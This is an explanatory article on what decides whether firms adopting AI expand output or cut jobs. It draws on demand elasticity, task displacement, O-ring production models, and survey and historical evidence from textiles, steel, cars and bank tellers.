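# What determines whether firms that adopt AI expand output or cut jobs

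## What a firm can do with a productivity gain

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools, such as chatbots that draft text and programs that read documents or write code, can let a firm's staff finish the same work in less time. Economists call a rise in output per worker a productivity gain. Managers can respond to it by selling more, employing fewer people, or doing some of both, so the gain alone does not determine how many people the firm will employ. Firms faced the same choice with power looms, assembly lines and industrial robots, and much of the theory that economists now apply to AI comes from studying those machines.

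At most firms AI has not yet visibly changed the number of jobs. In the winter of 2025–26 the US Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 2.3 percent said AI had raised employment, 2.0 percent said it had lowered it, and 95.7 percent said it had made no difference. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. Firms may misjudge AI's effect, but their answers suggest that job gains and job losses from AI are about equally common and both still rare.

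### Four uses of the same gain

A hypothetical bookkeeping firm of 100 people closes 100 sets of accounts a week, one per person. It buys AI software, and each person now closes 1.1 sets a week, a productivity gain of 10 percent. The firm can use that gain in several ways.

| What the firm does | Sets of accounts a week | People | Sets per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps output the same | 100 | 91 | 1.10 |
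| Keeps its people and sells more | 110 | 100 | 1.10 |
| Cuts its price and sells 5 percent more | 105 | 95 | 1.10 |
| Cuts its price and sells 20 percent more | 120 | 109 | 1.10 |
| Improves quality, develops new products or allows slack | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

If the firm has no more accounts to close than before, it needs about 91 people (100 divided by 1.1). Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes a more extreme case, in which a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker quadruples, and three of the four jobs are lost. Tawil expects this outcome where demand for a good or service is roughly fixed. Groceries are a fair example, since few people eat more because checkout is automatic.

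The firm can instead keep all 100 people and close 110 sets of accounts, if it has customers for the extra ten. A firm with a waiting list already has those customers and doesn't need to lower its price to attract them.

A firm without a waiting list may have to cut its price to sell more. If pay were the bookkeeping firm's only cost, the cost of each set of accounts would fall by about 9 percent. Real firms also pay for rent, materials and the AI software, so the same saving in time lowers their costs by less. How much of the saving reaches customers depends on pass-through, the percentage fall in price for each one percent fall in unit cost. Full pass-through would lower the bookkeeping firm's price by about 9 percent. If pass-through were half, the price would fall by about 4.5 percent and the owners would keep the rest of the saving as profit.

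How much more customers then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity sold when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the price drops by the full 9 percent. If customers buy 5 percent more, an elasticity of a little over one half, the firm needs only 95 people. If they buy 20 percent more, an elasticity of a little over two, it needs 109. The break-even elasticity, at which the extra sales exactly offset the saved labour, is between the two.

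In the last row of the table, the firm keeps its 100 people and its 100 sets of accounts. It uses the time saved, about nine people's worth, to check work twice, answer clients sooner, build a service that it does not yet sell, or give staff a less hurried week. This outcome is the easiest to overlook because sales, headcount and measured output per worker all stay the same, even though everyone does the old work faster. Bessen (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that better quality, customization and faster delivery can raise demand just as a lower price can, so time that a firm puts into its product this year may bring in customers later.

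### The headcount identity

One piece of arithmetic ties all these cases together:

**growth of headcount = growth of output − growth of output per worker**

Headcount is the number of people the firm employs. Output means volume, not revenue, so a firm with flat revenue and falling prices is producing more. The subtraction is slightly off for changes as large as 10 percent. In the first row of the table, it gives a loss of ten people, while division gives nine. For gains of a few percent, the difference hardly matters.

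*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) applies the identity to a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Together, these answers imply a rise in output of about 0.8 percent (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). Executives therefore expect to use roughly half of the gain to produce more and half to employ fewer people.

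The averages are rough because executives chose among five broad bands, such as a fall of more than 5 percent, and the economists gave each band a single value. Most firms, 63 percent, expected no effect on jobs. Employees in the United States saw it differently from executives. When asked the same questions, they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

An identity holds whatever the cause, so it cannot explain why a firm ends up in one row of the table rather than another. To explain that, economists separate two forces. The displacement effect is the fall in the labour needed for a given output when a machine or program takes over tasks. The scale effect is the rise in the labour needed because the firm produces more after its costs fall. In the bookkeeping firm that sells 20 percent more, displacement removes nine jobs and scale adds eighteen. Acemoglu and Restrepo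 (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use "displacement effect" in the same sense and call their counterpart of the scale effect the "productivity effect". They add another force, the arrival of new tasks that people do better than machines, and reject the presumption that a technology must increase the demand for labour just because it raises productivity.

### Firm, industry and economy

The effect on jobs can also depend on whether one counts them at the firm, in its industry or across the economy. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has a rival that also has 100 people and handles 100 sets of accounts a week, but does not use AI. The first firm cuts its price and takes 20 clients from the rival. It now needs 109 people, and the rival, with 80 clients left, needs 80. The first firm has grown by 9 percent, but the two firms' combined employment has fallen from 200 to 189. Clients also pay less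 for bookkeeping, and if they spend the savings on restaurants or new shopfronts, other industries hire and total employment may rise.

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015, of which 598 bought industrial robots. Employment grew by 10.9 percent more at the firms that bought robots than at other firms in the same industry and area, allowing for initial size and productivity. But an increase of 20 percentage points in robot adoption across an industry, about the average in the sample, was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in the industry's employment, because rivals shrank. Firms with good prospects may also be more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not account for all of the 10.9 percent.

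Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, studied 28 industries in 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007. They measured technical progress by total factor productivity, the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. They used productivity growth in the same industry in other countries, to avoid mistaking a domestic boom for technical progress. They estimate that productivity growth cut employment in the industries where it happened by about 8.2 percent over the 37 years, but raised employment across the whole economy by about 18 log points, or roughly 20 percent. Most of the difference came from hiring in industries that bought from the more productive ones, and from rising incomes, which increased demand in the rest of the economy.

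A statistical model predicts these effects, and the measure covers progress of every kind, so the 18 log points are not a forecast for AI. The study does show that a finding can be true of an industry but misleading about the whole economy.

Yotzov and colleagues calculate that the 0.7 percent job cut the executives forecast would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. Total employment could move differently, because that figure only adds up what existing firms expect to do. The survey leaves out firms that do not exist yet and does not cover how people will respond to the higher incomes or lower prices that a productivity gain brings.

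### What the studies count

Many studies of AI and jobs use exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, without observing whether firms use AI. A bookkeeper's job may be highly exposed even at a firm that has never bought an AI licence. Adoption is a firm's sustained use of AI in its work, which researchers measure through survey answers, payments to AI vendors or software licences.

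Occupations' exposure to AI and their use of it differ widely in practice. Brookings, a research institute, notes in a review of the evidence that several clerical and office occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) objects that existing exposure measures capture whether automating a task is feasible but ignore the economic, legal and social conditions that determine whether and how fast a firm will do it. Tawil therefore treats such figures as an upper bound on what AI could automate. Jobs in exposed occupations may fall because of AI or because of something else those occupations share, such as heavy hiring during the pandemic.

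Adoption is closer to what matters here, though estimates of it depend heavily on the question asked. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 24.6 percent by late September. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives around December 2025 and found that 78 percent of US firms used AI. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since the Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, while the executives ticked items on a list that ran from text generation to robotics. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) cites a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI, which produces text,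 images or code, for work.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI use in any business function, not only in producing goods or services, which raised the measured adoption rate from about 10 percent to about 18 percent. Large firms are more likely to adopt AI, and the rate was 40.7 percent among firms with 250 or more staff in the Bureau's October figures, which Willison (2026) charts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The share of people who work at an adopting firm is therefore well above the share of firms that adopt. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports 32 percent and 18 percent respectively around the turn of the year.

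Whether a firm has cut jobs also depends on whether one measures headcount, hiring or hours. Suppose that 15 of the bookkeeping firm's 100 employees leave in an ordinary year and that it normally replaces them all. It can shrink to 91 by hiring six people and dismissing nobody. Headcount then falls by 9 percent and hiring by 60 percent, so a researcher who counts new hires will report a much larger change than one who counts everyone on the payroll. The firm can also keep all 100 people and shorten the week from 40 hours to a little over 36, in which case only hours fall.

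UK firms that foresaw AI job cuts expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, according to a survey by Yotzov and colleagues. The French robot study instead measures employment as hours worked. Such differences in what is measured may explain some of the conflict among studies of firms that have adopted generative AI. Company announcements are a weaker guide than any of these measures because, as Brookings warns, a chief executive can find it more flattering to blame AI for layoffs than to admit having hired too many people.

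### Four answers

Economists and management researchers disagree about what determines how a firm uses a productivity gain. A person can hold more than one of their views, and Acemoglu and Restrepo have contributed to two.

- **Customers.** Bessen holds that jobs grow when lower prices bring in enough extra sales to outweigh the labour saved, and shrink once customers already have most of what they want.
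- **Tasks.** Acemoglu and Restrepo hold that the result depends on which tasks machines take over, how far the savings raise demand for the work that people keep, and whether new tasks for people appear.
- **Competition.** Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo hold that an adopter can add staff through business stealing, which means winning customers from rivals, who then employ fewer people.
- **Managers.** Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues lend support to the view that managers decide, since the same technology can replace workers in one setting and assist them in another, depending on how firms divide up the work.

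## The view that customer demand decides

During the nineteenth century, power looms automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, attributes the increase to cheaper cloth. Because each yard needed less labour, competition among mills lowered its price, and people bought so much more cloth that the mills needed extra weavers. Sales had to grow about fiftyfold just to keep the same number of weavers employed, and they evidently grew by more.

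James Bessen, who studies technology and work at Boston University's law school, bases the demand view on cases like this. Economists call demand elastic when its price elasticity is above one and inelastic when it is below one. Autor and Salomons's *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?* lists elastic demand first among the reasons why rising productivity need not mean fewer jobs.

### From the price of cloth to the number of weavers

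Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, models a whole industry that makes cloth. The argument takes three steps.

1. Output equals labour times output per worker. If the industry employs L workers and each makes A yards, it produces A × L yards.
2. Competition drives the price down to cost, and labour is the only cost. The price is therefore the wage divided by output per worker, p = w / A. If a weaver earns $10 a day and weaves 10 yards, cloth costs $1 a yard. If the weaver's output doubles to 20 yards, the price falls to 50 cents.
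3. Mills make as much cloth as customers buy at that price, an amount that Bessen calls D(p). Employment is therefore demand divided by output per worker, L = D(p) / A.

Suppose output per worker now rises by 1 percent. Each yard needs 1 percent less labour, and the price falls by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 1.5 percent more cloth and employment rises by about 0.5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 0.5 percent more and employment falls by about 0.5 percent. In general:

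**percentage change in employment = (price elasticity − 1) × percentage change in output per worker**

The break-even elasticity in this model is exactly 1. (The bookkeeping firm in the previous section needed 10 percent more sales from a 9 percent price cut, a ratio of about 1.1. The difference comes from working in percentages of a fairly large change, and it disappears for small gains.)

In the same equations, output per worker equals the wage divided by the price, so employment equals customers' total spending on cloth divided by the wage. At a given wage, cheaper cloth adds jobs only if people buy enough extra yards that their total spending on cloth rises.

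Whether jobs grow or shrink thus depends on the elasticity of demand, and how quickly they do so depends on productivity growth. If demand is elastic, a technology that improves twice as fast adds jobs twice as fast. Bessen uses this result to argue against the common fear that computers will cause unemployment because they improve so quickly, but acknowledges that faster progress also makes demand stop being elastic sooner.

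### What the model leaves out

Most firms differ from these mills because labour is only part of their costs and they may not pass on the whole saving. To allow for this, let s be labour's share of unit cost, f the pass-through and e the price elasticity of demand. Suppose for now that the firm uses its other inputs in fixed proportion to output, so that each set of accounts still needs the same office space.

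A productivity gain of g percent cuts the labour needed per unit by about g percent. Unit cost falls by only s × g, because the gain affects only the labour part of it. The price falls by f × s × g, and sales rise by e × f × s × g. Subtracting the labour saved gives:

**percentage change in employment ≈ (e × f × s − 1) × g**

The table shows this calculation for a 10 percent gain at a firm where labour makes up 60 percent of unit cost and pass-through is 0.8.

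| | Elasticity of 1.5 | Elasticity of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour needed per unit | −10% | −10% |
| Unit cost | −6% | −6% |
| Price | −4.8% | −4.8% |
| Sales | +7.2% | +12% |
| Employment | −2.8% | +2% |

In Bessen's model an elasticity of 1.5 would have raised employment by 5 percent. Here it leads to job losses, because less than half of the productivity gain reaches the customer as a lower price. The break-even elasticity is 1 / (f × s), or about 2.1. If the firm passed on only half of its savings, the break-even would be 3.3. If labour were only 30 percent of cost and pass-through stayed at 0.8, it would be 4.2. (The formula is an approximation. Exact compounding gives a rise of 1.6 percent in the last column instead of 2 percent.)

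Fixed proportions are a strong assumption. When staff do more work in an hour, their work becomes cheaper relative to equipment or outside contractors, and the firm may shift some work from these to staff. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage rise in the ratio of staff work to other inputs when staff work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to them. The shift adds σ × (1 − s) × g to employment. With σ at 0.5, it adds 2 percentage points, so the loss of 2.8 percent shrinks to 0.8 percent and the gain of 2 percent grows to 4 percent. The break-even elasticity of demand falls to about 1.7. But the shift favours staff only if AI makes them faster at work they still do. If the software can do the work without them, the firm may shift work from staff to software instead.

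The software also costs money. If AI fees come to k percent of the old unit cost, then:

**percentage change in employment ≈ e × f × (s × g − k) + σ × (1 − s) × g − g**

Suppose the fees come to 1 percent of the old unit cost and, to isolate their effect, that σ is zero. Unit cost then falls by 5 percent and the price by 4 percent. With an elasticity of 2.5, sales rise by 10 percent, just enough to offset the labour saved. Fees of 6 percent would use up the entire saving. The firm would still need fewer people for each set of accounts, but it would have no saving to pass on to customers, so its sales would not rise.

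Bessen could leave these terms out because prices in the industries he studied moved largely as the model predicts. If the model's second step holds, the ratio of the wage to the price should rise in proportion to output per worker. Bessen finds that the two have a correlation of 0.98 in textiles and 0.88 in steel. The steel correlation is also 0.98 up to 1974, after which energy and materials made up a much larger share of the cost of steel.

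The proportion holds if labour's share of cost stays constant, which can happen when an industry starts using its machines and materials more efficiently as well as its labour. The break-even elasticity is then 1, even if the industry has large costs besides labour. But AI that speeds up a firm's staff this year doesn't change its rent, so the higher break-even is a better guide for a single firm adopting AI in the short run. That firm may also face a higher elasticity than its industry does, because it can win customers from its rivals.

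### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen tested the model on up to two centuries of US records for cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles. He measured output in yards of cloth (including synthetic cloth from 1930 on), tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks. He then added net imports and divided by the population to get consumption per person. He did not adjust for quality, so a car built in 1910 counts the same as one built in 2007.

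Employment in all three industries followed an upside-down U, rising for decades while productivity grew quickly, then falling while productivity kept growing. Car jobs peaked nearly a century after textile jobs. In 1958, mills weaving broad cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers and steelworks more than 500,000. By 2011, those numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000.

Bessen then fitted a demand curve to each industry's consumption per head and calculated the price elasticity at the start and end of the period.

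| Industry | Annual growth of output per hour | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.9% | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 2.4% | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 1.4% | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In 1810 a 10 percent fall in the price of cotton cloth would have raised purchases by about 21 percent, compared with about 0.2 percent by 1995. The effect of elastic demand is clearest in the nineteenth century, when output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Making the cloth therefore took roughly three times as many hours of work at the end of the century as at the start.

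Two other explanations for the upside-down U fit the records less well. One is that jobs disappear when productivity grows unusually fast. But Bessen points out that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when jobs were rising and when they were falling. In the nineteenth century, productivity grew more slowly in farming (2.3 to 2.6 percent a year for corn, oats and wheat) than in textiles and steel (about 3 percent), yet workers were moving out of farming and into the mills.

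The other explanation is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities such as clothing as they grow richer. But cloth was also a necessity in 1820, and demand for it still soared. Prices also changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, US output per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and the price of cloth fell correspondingly.

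These elasticities describe consumption per head, so population growth can keep an industry's total employment rising for years after the elasticity drops below 1. If output per worker grows by 3 percent a year and the population by 1 percent, jobs increase until the elasticity falls to two-thirds.

Foreign trade eventually broke the link between American demand and American jobs. For 2011 the model predicts 98,000 textile workers, about six times the actual number. Mills lost their customers when foreign clothing makers, who used foreign cloth, displaced American ones. Bessen attributes 71 percent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 to productivity growth that demand did not match, but only 35 percent of those lost after 1995. For steel, the share from 1950 to 2011 is 80 percent.

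### Why demand becomes satiated

In the early nineteenth century the average American adult had one set of clothing. Households made much of their own cloth, slowly, and the cloth they could buy was expensive. When the price fell, people bought more clothes. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so they didn't buy much more when the price fell further.

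Bessen turns this history into a general argument with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people put the same good to uses of very different value. If stone gets cheaper, those who already buy it pay less, and others start using it for paving or in place of brick. Customers buy a good for every use that is worth more to them than the price. A price cut therefore brings in a lot of new demand when the price is high and only the most valuable uses are worth it, but less when the price is low and customers already buy the good for most uses.

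A made-up example shows how this produces an upside-down U in jobs. Suppose customers could use up to 100 pieces of cloth a day, and the value they place on each piece is spread evenly between nothing and $100. Weavers earn $100 a day, and the price of a piece equals the labour cost of making it, as in Bessen's model.

| Pieces per weaver per day | Price | Pieces sold per day | Price elasticity | Weavers |
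|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $90 | 10 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 1.4 | $70 | 30 | 2.3 | 21 |
| 2 | $50 | 50 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 3.3 | $30 | 70 | 0.4 | 21 |
| 10 | $10 | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |

Employment peaks where the elasticity passes through 1, even though customers' tastes have not changed. Bessen proves that the same happens when values follow other common patterns, including the bell curve, if the price starts high enough and falls far enough. He fitted the three industries with a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of very valuable uses.

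If this account is right, the same technology should do more for employment in markets with unmet demand than in satiated ones. Bessen tested this with US government surveys that occasionally asked people, between 1984 and 2003, whether they used a computer at work. For 227 industries, he compared the share of hours worked by computer users with the growth of total hours afterwards, up to 2007. He assumed, without measuring it, that demand for manufactured goods was closer to satiated than demand for other things.

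In the basic comparison, computer use was associated with about 3 percent slower growth a year in manufacturing and about 1 percent faster growth elsewhere, though the gain outside manufacturing was small enough that it could be due to chance. The results depended on the method. Comparing each industry only with itself over time gave losses in both groups, with larger losses in manufacturing.

Industries that were already growing may have bought more computers, so Bessen also predicted computer use from how sedentary each industry's work had been in 1977, before computers were common. With this method, he found clear job growth from computer use outside manufacturing and almost no effect within it. Manufacturing did worse in all his estimates, as the theory implies, but in this one the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger on which industries fare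 worse than on whether computers added jobs overall.

### Bank tellers before and after mobile banking

The best-known modern example supporting the demand view is the bank teller. In 1969, a bank on Long Island became the first in the US to install a cash machine. There were about 100,000 machines by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015, according to *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. The machines took over two of the tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits, but the number of teller jobs did not decline as the machines spread.

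Bessen gives two reasons. First, the machines made branches cheaper to run. In the average urban market, a branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches to win market share, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Second, the work that the machines could not do became more valuable. Tellers who knew their customers, particularly small business owners, could sell them profitable services. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, mentions some evidence that banks have hired more tellers with college degrees, and at higher wages.

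However, Bessen's figures for urban branches imply a small loss of teller jobs. If each branch has 35 percent fewer tellers and there are 43 percent more branches, the number of tellers falls by about 7 percent. Banks would have needed about 54 percent more branches to keep the number level. Total teller jobs still held up, perhaps because the totals cover more than the urban markets. Expansion offset most of the labour saved at urban branches, but the effect was weaker than in weaving, where the number of workers grew.

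Banks used the savings to open branches closer to people, and each bank hoped to take customers from its rivals. Customers responded to convenience rather than a lower price, so the mechanism also differs somewhat from the one in Bessen's model, in which customers buy more of a product because it has become cheaper.

Banks were still expanding in the mid-2000s. *Tellers*, an entry in a US government careers handbook, counted 608,000 teller jobs in 2006 and projected 689,000 by 2016, as banks opened branches in grocery stores and shopping malls and kept them open longer. It also predicted that telephone and internet banking would eventually reduce the need for tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 jobs in 2025, 44 percent fewer than in 2006 and less than half the handbook's projection for 2016. The Bureau expects 294,500 by 2035. It expects the number of branches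 to keep falling as customers deposit checks by phone, and newer cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers each remaining branch needs.

Jiang, Yu and Zhang traced part of the decline in bank branches to mobile phones. They studied the gradual arrival of 3G networks, which made mobile banking practical, and found that banks extended their lending to more places while shrinking their branch networks. The pandemic then sped up the change. Phone-location data in *Branch Banking*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, show that visits fell steeply between 2019 and 2021. Closures jumped, especially at large banks with good online services.

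Cash machines and phones both automated tellers' work, but cash machines made branches cheaper to run, while phones gave customers a reason not to visit them. Bessen's model excludes the phone's effect because it assumes that a product either has no close substitutes or has substitutes whose prices hardly change. Yet a similar substitution happened in one of the industries he studied. As car jobs grew, American production of carriages, buggies and sulkies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921, and carriage makers lost their work even though people wanted more transport than ever.

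For AI, then, the relevant elasticity is that of demand for what a firm's own employees produce. Demand for legal advice or banking as a whole may be very elastic, but that does not help a firm whose customers can get the advice from a chatbot.

### Knowing the elasticity in advance

Elasticity is measured at one price, so it can mislead when the price changes a lot. In the made-up cloth market, demand at $70 is elastic, at 2.3, and a modest gain in productivity adds jobs. But if a new machine cuts the price from $70 to $10, the number of weavers drops from 21 to 9. An economist who multiplied the starting elasticity by the productivity gain would have predicted a large rise in jobs. For a large gain, economists need to estimate total customer spending at the new price, which is harder to know because nobody has yet bought at that price.

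Bessen accepts that elasticities fall, but in 2018 he limited his argument to the next 10 or 20 years. He expected elasticities to change only modestly over that period, at least where AI serves the same markets as earlier computer systems. Businesses had been automating accounting and lending since the 1950s without large job losses, and the number of paralegals rose when software began to search legal documents for evidence. Beyond 20 years, he thought demand for finance and health care might also become satiated. The timing depends on how fast costs fall. The elasticity of demand for cotton took more than a century to fall from above 2 to near zero, while productivity grew about 3 percent a year. If AI halves the cost of a service in a few years, the elasticity of demand for it could fall much faster.

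Critics can also object that the demand view explains outcomes only after the fact, since one can always say that an industry that grew after automating had elastic demand. Bessen's model is less open to this objection, because a single curve with three fitted numbers accounts for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption per head in each industry. But he fitted the curve to records that already included the slowdown. One of the three numbers is the most cloth, steel or cars that people would ever want, and someone in 1850 could hardly have estimated that from sales that were still climbing.

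Booming demand might affect productivity, so Bessen checked his results by predicting consumption again from the calendar year alone, using simpler curves. The two sets of predictions were very similar, with correlations of 0.97 for textiles, 0.99 for steel and 0.75 for vehicles. This suggests that booms were not distorting the results. But it also means that anything else that changed steadily over the period, such as tastes or the arrival of rival materials, could produce much the same curve. The history is consistent with falling prices raising demand until people had enough, but the case for that explanation rests more on the size of the price changes than on how well the curves fit.

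A firm or forecaster without an estimate of elasticity can still look for unmet need. Bessen expects demand to be elastic where many people go without a product, or have varied uses for it that are too expensive at the current price, as with cloth in 1810. He also warns that past forecasts of mass unemployment reliably missed major new uses of technology. New products can raise demand in ways that no study of existing sales would reveal. Economists have begun to estimate elasticities for the kinds of work that AI does, and these estimates can test the view better than history can.

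The argument also depends on people still doing part of the work. If a machine does all of it, higher demand creates no production jobs. Bessen considered full automation of an occupation rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. In 2018 he thought that AI might soon fully automate some drivers' and warehouse workers' jobs but would take over only some of the tasks in most other jobs. AI systems can now do far more than they could then, and the elasticity of demand matters for a given job only while the firm still needs a person for some of its tasks.

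## The view that the tasks left to people decide

Extra sales create jobs only where the work still needs people. Some economists therefore argue that the outcome depends on which tasks AI takes over and how those tasks fit with the rest of the job.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent, which could grow to fill the working day. Joshua Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers might instead have less legal work to do, and that firms would then need fewer of them. If the last tenth does fill the day, each lawyer handles about ten times as many cases, so the firm needs about ten times as many cases to keep them all.

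### Displacement, cheaper output and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo describe production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm assigns to people or machines. Displacement happens when a task moves from people to machines, and the scale effect adds jobs only in the tasks that people keep. New tasks create extra demand for labour, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm divides a set of accounts into ten tasks that cost $10 each. Staff do eight of them and older software does two. The firm then buys an AI program that matches receipts to payments, leaving staff with seven. Each set of accounts now takes 12.5 percent less labour, so the firm must sell about 14 percent more sets to keep all its staff. Its chances of selling that many depend on what the program costs.

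| | Program costs $9.50 a set | Program costs $1 a set |
|---|---|---|
| Labour needed per set | −12.5% | −12.5% |
| Cost of a set (was $100) | $99.50 | $91 |
| Fall in price, if customers get the whole saving | 0.5% | 9% |
| Price elasticity needed to keep all jobs | about 29 | about 1.6 |

Displacement is the same in both columns, but only the cheap program lets the firm cut its price by much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like the expensive program "so-so" because they are good enough for firms to adopt but don't make output much cheaper. An AI tool that costs barely less than a clerk can therefore be worse for clerks than one that does the same task for almost nothing.

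The firm might also start a new service, such as explaining the accounts to each client, that takes $10 of staff time. If clients were willing to pay for it, staff would again do eight tasks, and each set of accounts would need as much labour as before.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred the movement of tasks from industry data, so anything else that reduced workers' share of an industry's income, such as higher profit margins, could look like displacement.

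### When the qualities of tasks multiply

An exposure score adds up a job's tasks as if automating one had no effect on how well people did the others. Imas and Shukla, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, think this is wrong for most jobs, because one badly done task can spoil the whole result, as when a cook gets most of a recipe right but still serves a bad dish.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this theory to AI. In its model, a job's output is the product of the qualities of its tasks, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the others.

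In Imas and Shukla's simple version, a worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the hours it gets multiplied by a, the worker's productivity. If the hours are divided evenly, each task has quality q = a × h / n, and output is qⁿ.

The firm now rents software that does k of the tasks at quality θ. The worker spreads the same hours over the remaining n − k tasks, so the quality of each rises from q to q × n / (n − k). Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Output becomes θᵏ × (q × n / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and dividing by the old output gives:

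**output after ÷ output before = (θ / q)ᵏ × (n / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ**

Output rises when the right-hand side is greater than 1. The factor with θ compares the software's work with the worker's earlier work on the same tasks. The other factor measures the gain from focus and is greater than 1 as long as the worker keeps at least one task.

If a job has five tasks and software does one of them exactly as well as the worker did, the worker can spend 25 percent more time on each of the other four and do each 25 percent better. These improvements multiply, so output rises to 1.25⁴, or about 2.4 times what it was. Output could still rise if the software did its task less than half as well as the worker did. The table continues the example, with software matching the worker's former quality each time.

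| Tasks that software does | Worker's hours per remaining task (40-hour week) | Output per worker | Quality software needs on the latest task to raise output (worker's former quality = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.0 | 1.25 |

The right-hand column rises because the worker gets better at the remaining tasks as others are automated. By the time two tasks remain, the worker does each 2.5 times as well as at the start, so software that only matches the starting standard would make the product worse. The remaining tasks are called bottleneck tasks because they limit what the whole job produces and AI cannot yet do them well enough. Since each round of automation makes these tasks more valuable, Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' pay.

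The focus mechanism need not preserve workers' jobs. If each worker produces 2.4 times as much, a firm of 100 people can make its old output with 41. It keeps all 100 only if sales also rise 2.4 times, whether customers buy more units or pay for better ones. If the tasks were separate, so that saving a fifth of the time let each person do a quarter more work, the firm would still need 80 people to make its old output. The focus mechanism therefore makes each worker more valuable but, when sales are flat, makes more of them redundant than if the tasks were separate. Gans and Goldfarb say that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, but this holds only if customers want the extra output.

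The example shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size, which depends largely on the simple version's assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. Under that assumption, a worker who doubled the hours on all five tasks would produce 32 times as much, which no firm would expect. If quality instead rose with the square root of time, automating one of the five tasks would raise output about 1.6 times.

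When software takes the fifth task, there is nothing left for the worker to focus on, and the job disappears however strong demand is.

### Jobs with few tasks

Imas and Shukla conclude that having few tasks is itself a risk factor for a job. If software automates one task of 20, the firm still needs a person for the other 19, but if it automates a job's only task, the job disappears. Firms also have more reason to pay for automation that removes a whole job.

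They imagine that automating a task costs $10 million. Suppose the firm has 100 workers who cost $80,000 a year each, or $8 million in all. If the task is the only one left in the job, the firm recovers its money in 15 months. If the task takes up a twentieth of everyone's time, the firm saves at most $400,000 a year and waits 25 years. (This counts only saved wages. A firm that can sell the better work that comes from focus has a reason to automate part of a complex job too.)

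About 3 million Americans drive trucks. On long-haul routes the job is mostly driving, since other people load the truck and plan its route. Companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run driverless trucks on a limited set of roads. A management consultant does research, analyses data, prepares presentations, talks to clients and coordinates a team. If an AI system drafts the analysis and slides, the consultant may be able to spend more time with clients. Imas and Shukla think the driver's job is in more danger because automating one task would replace most of it, although the consultant usually has a much higher AI exposure score. They worry about warehouse jobs for the same reason.

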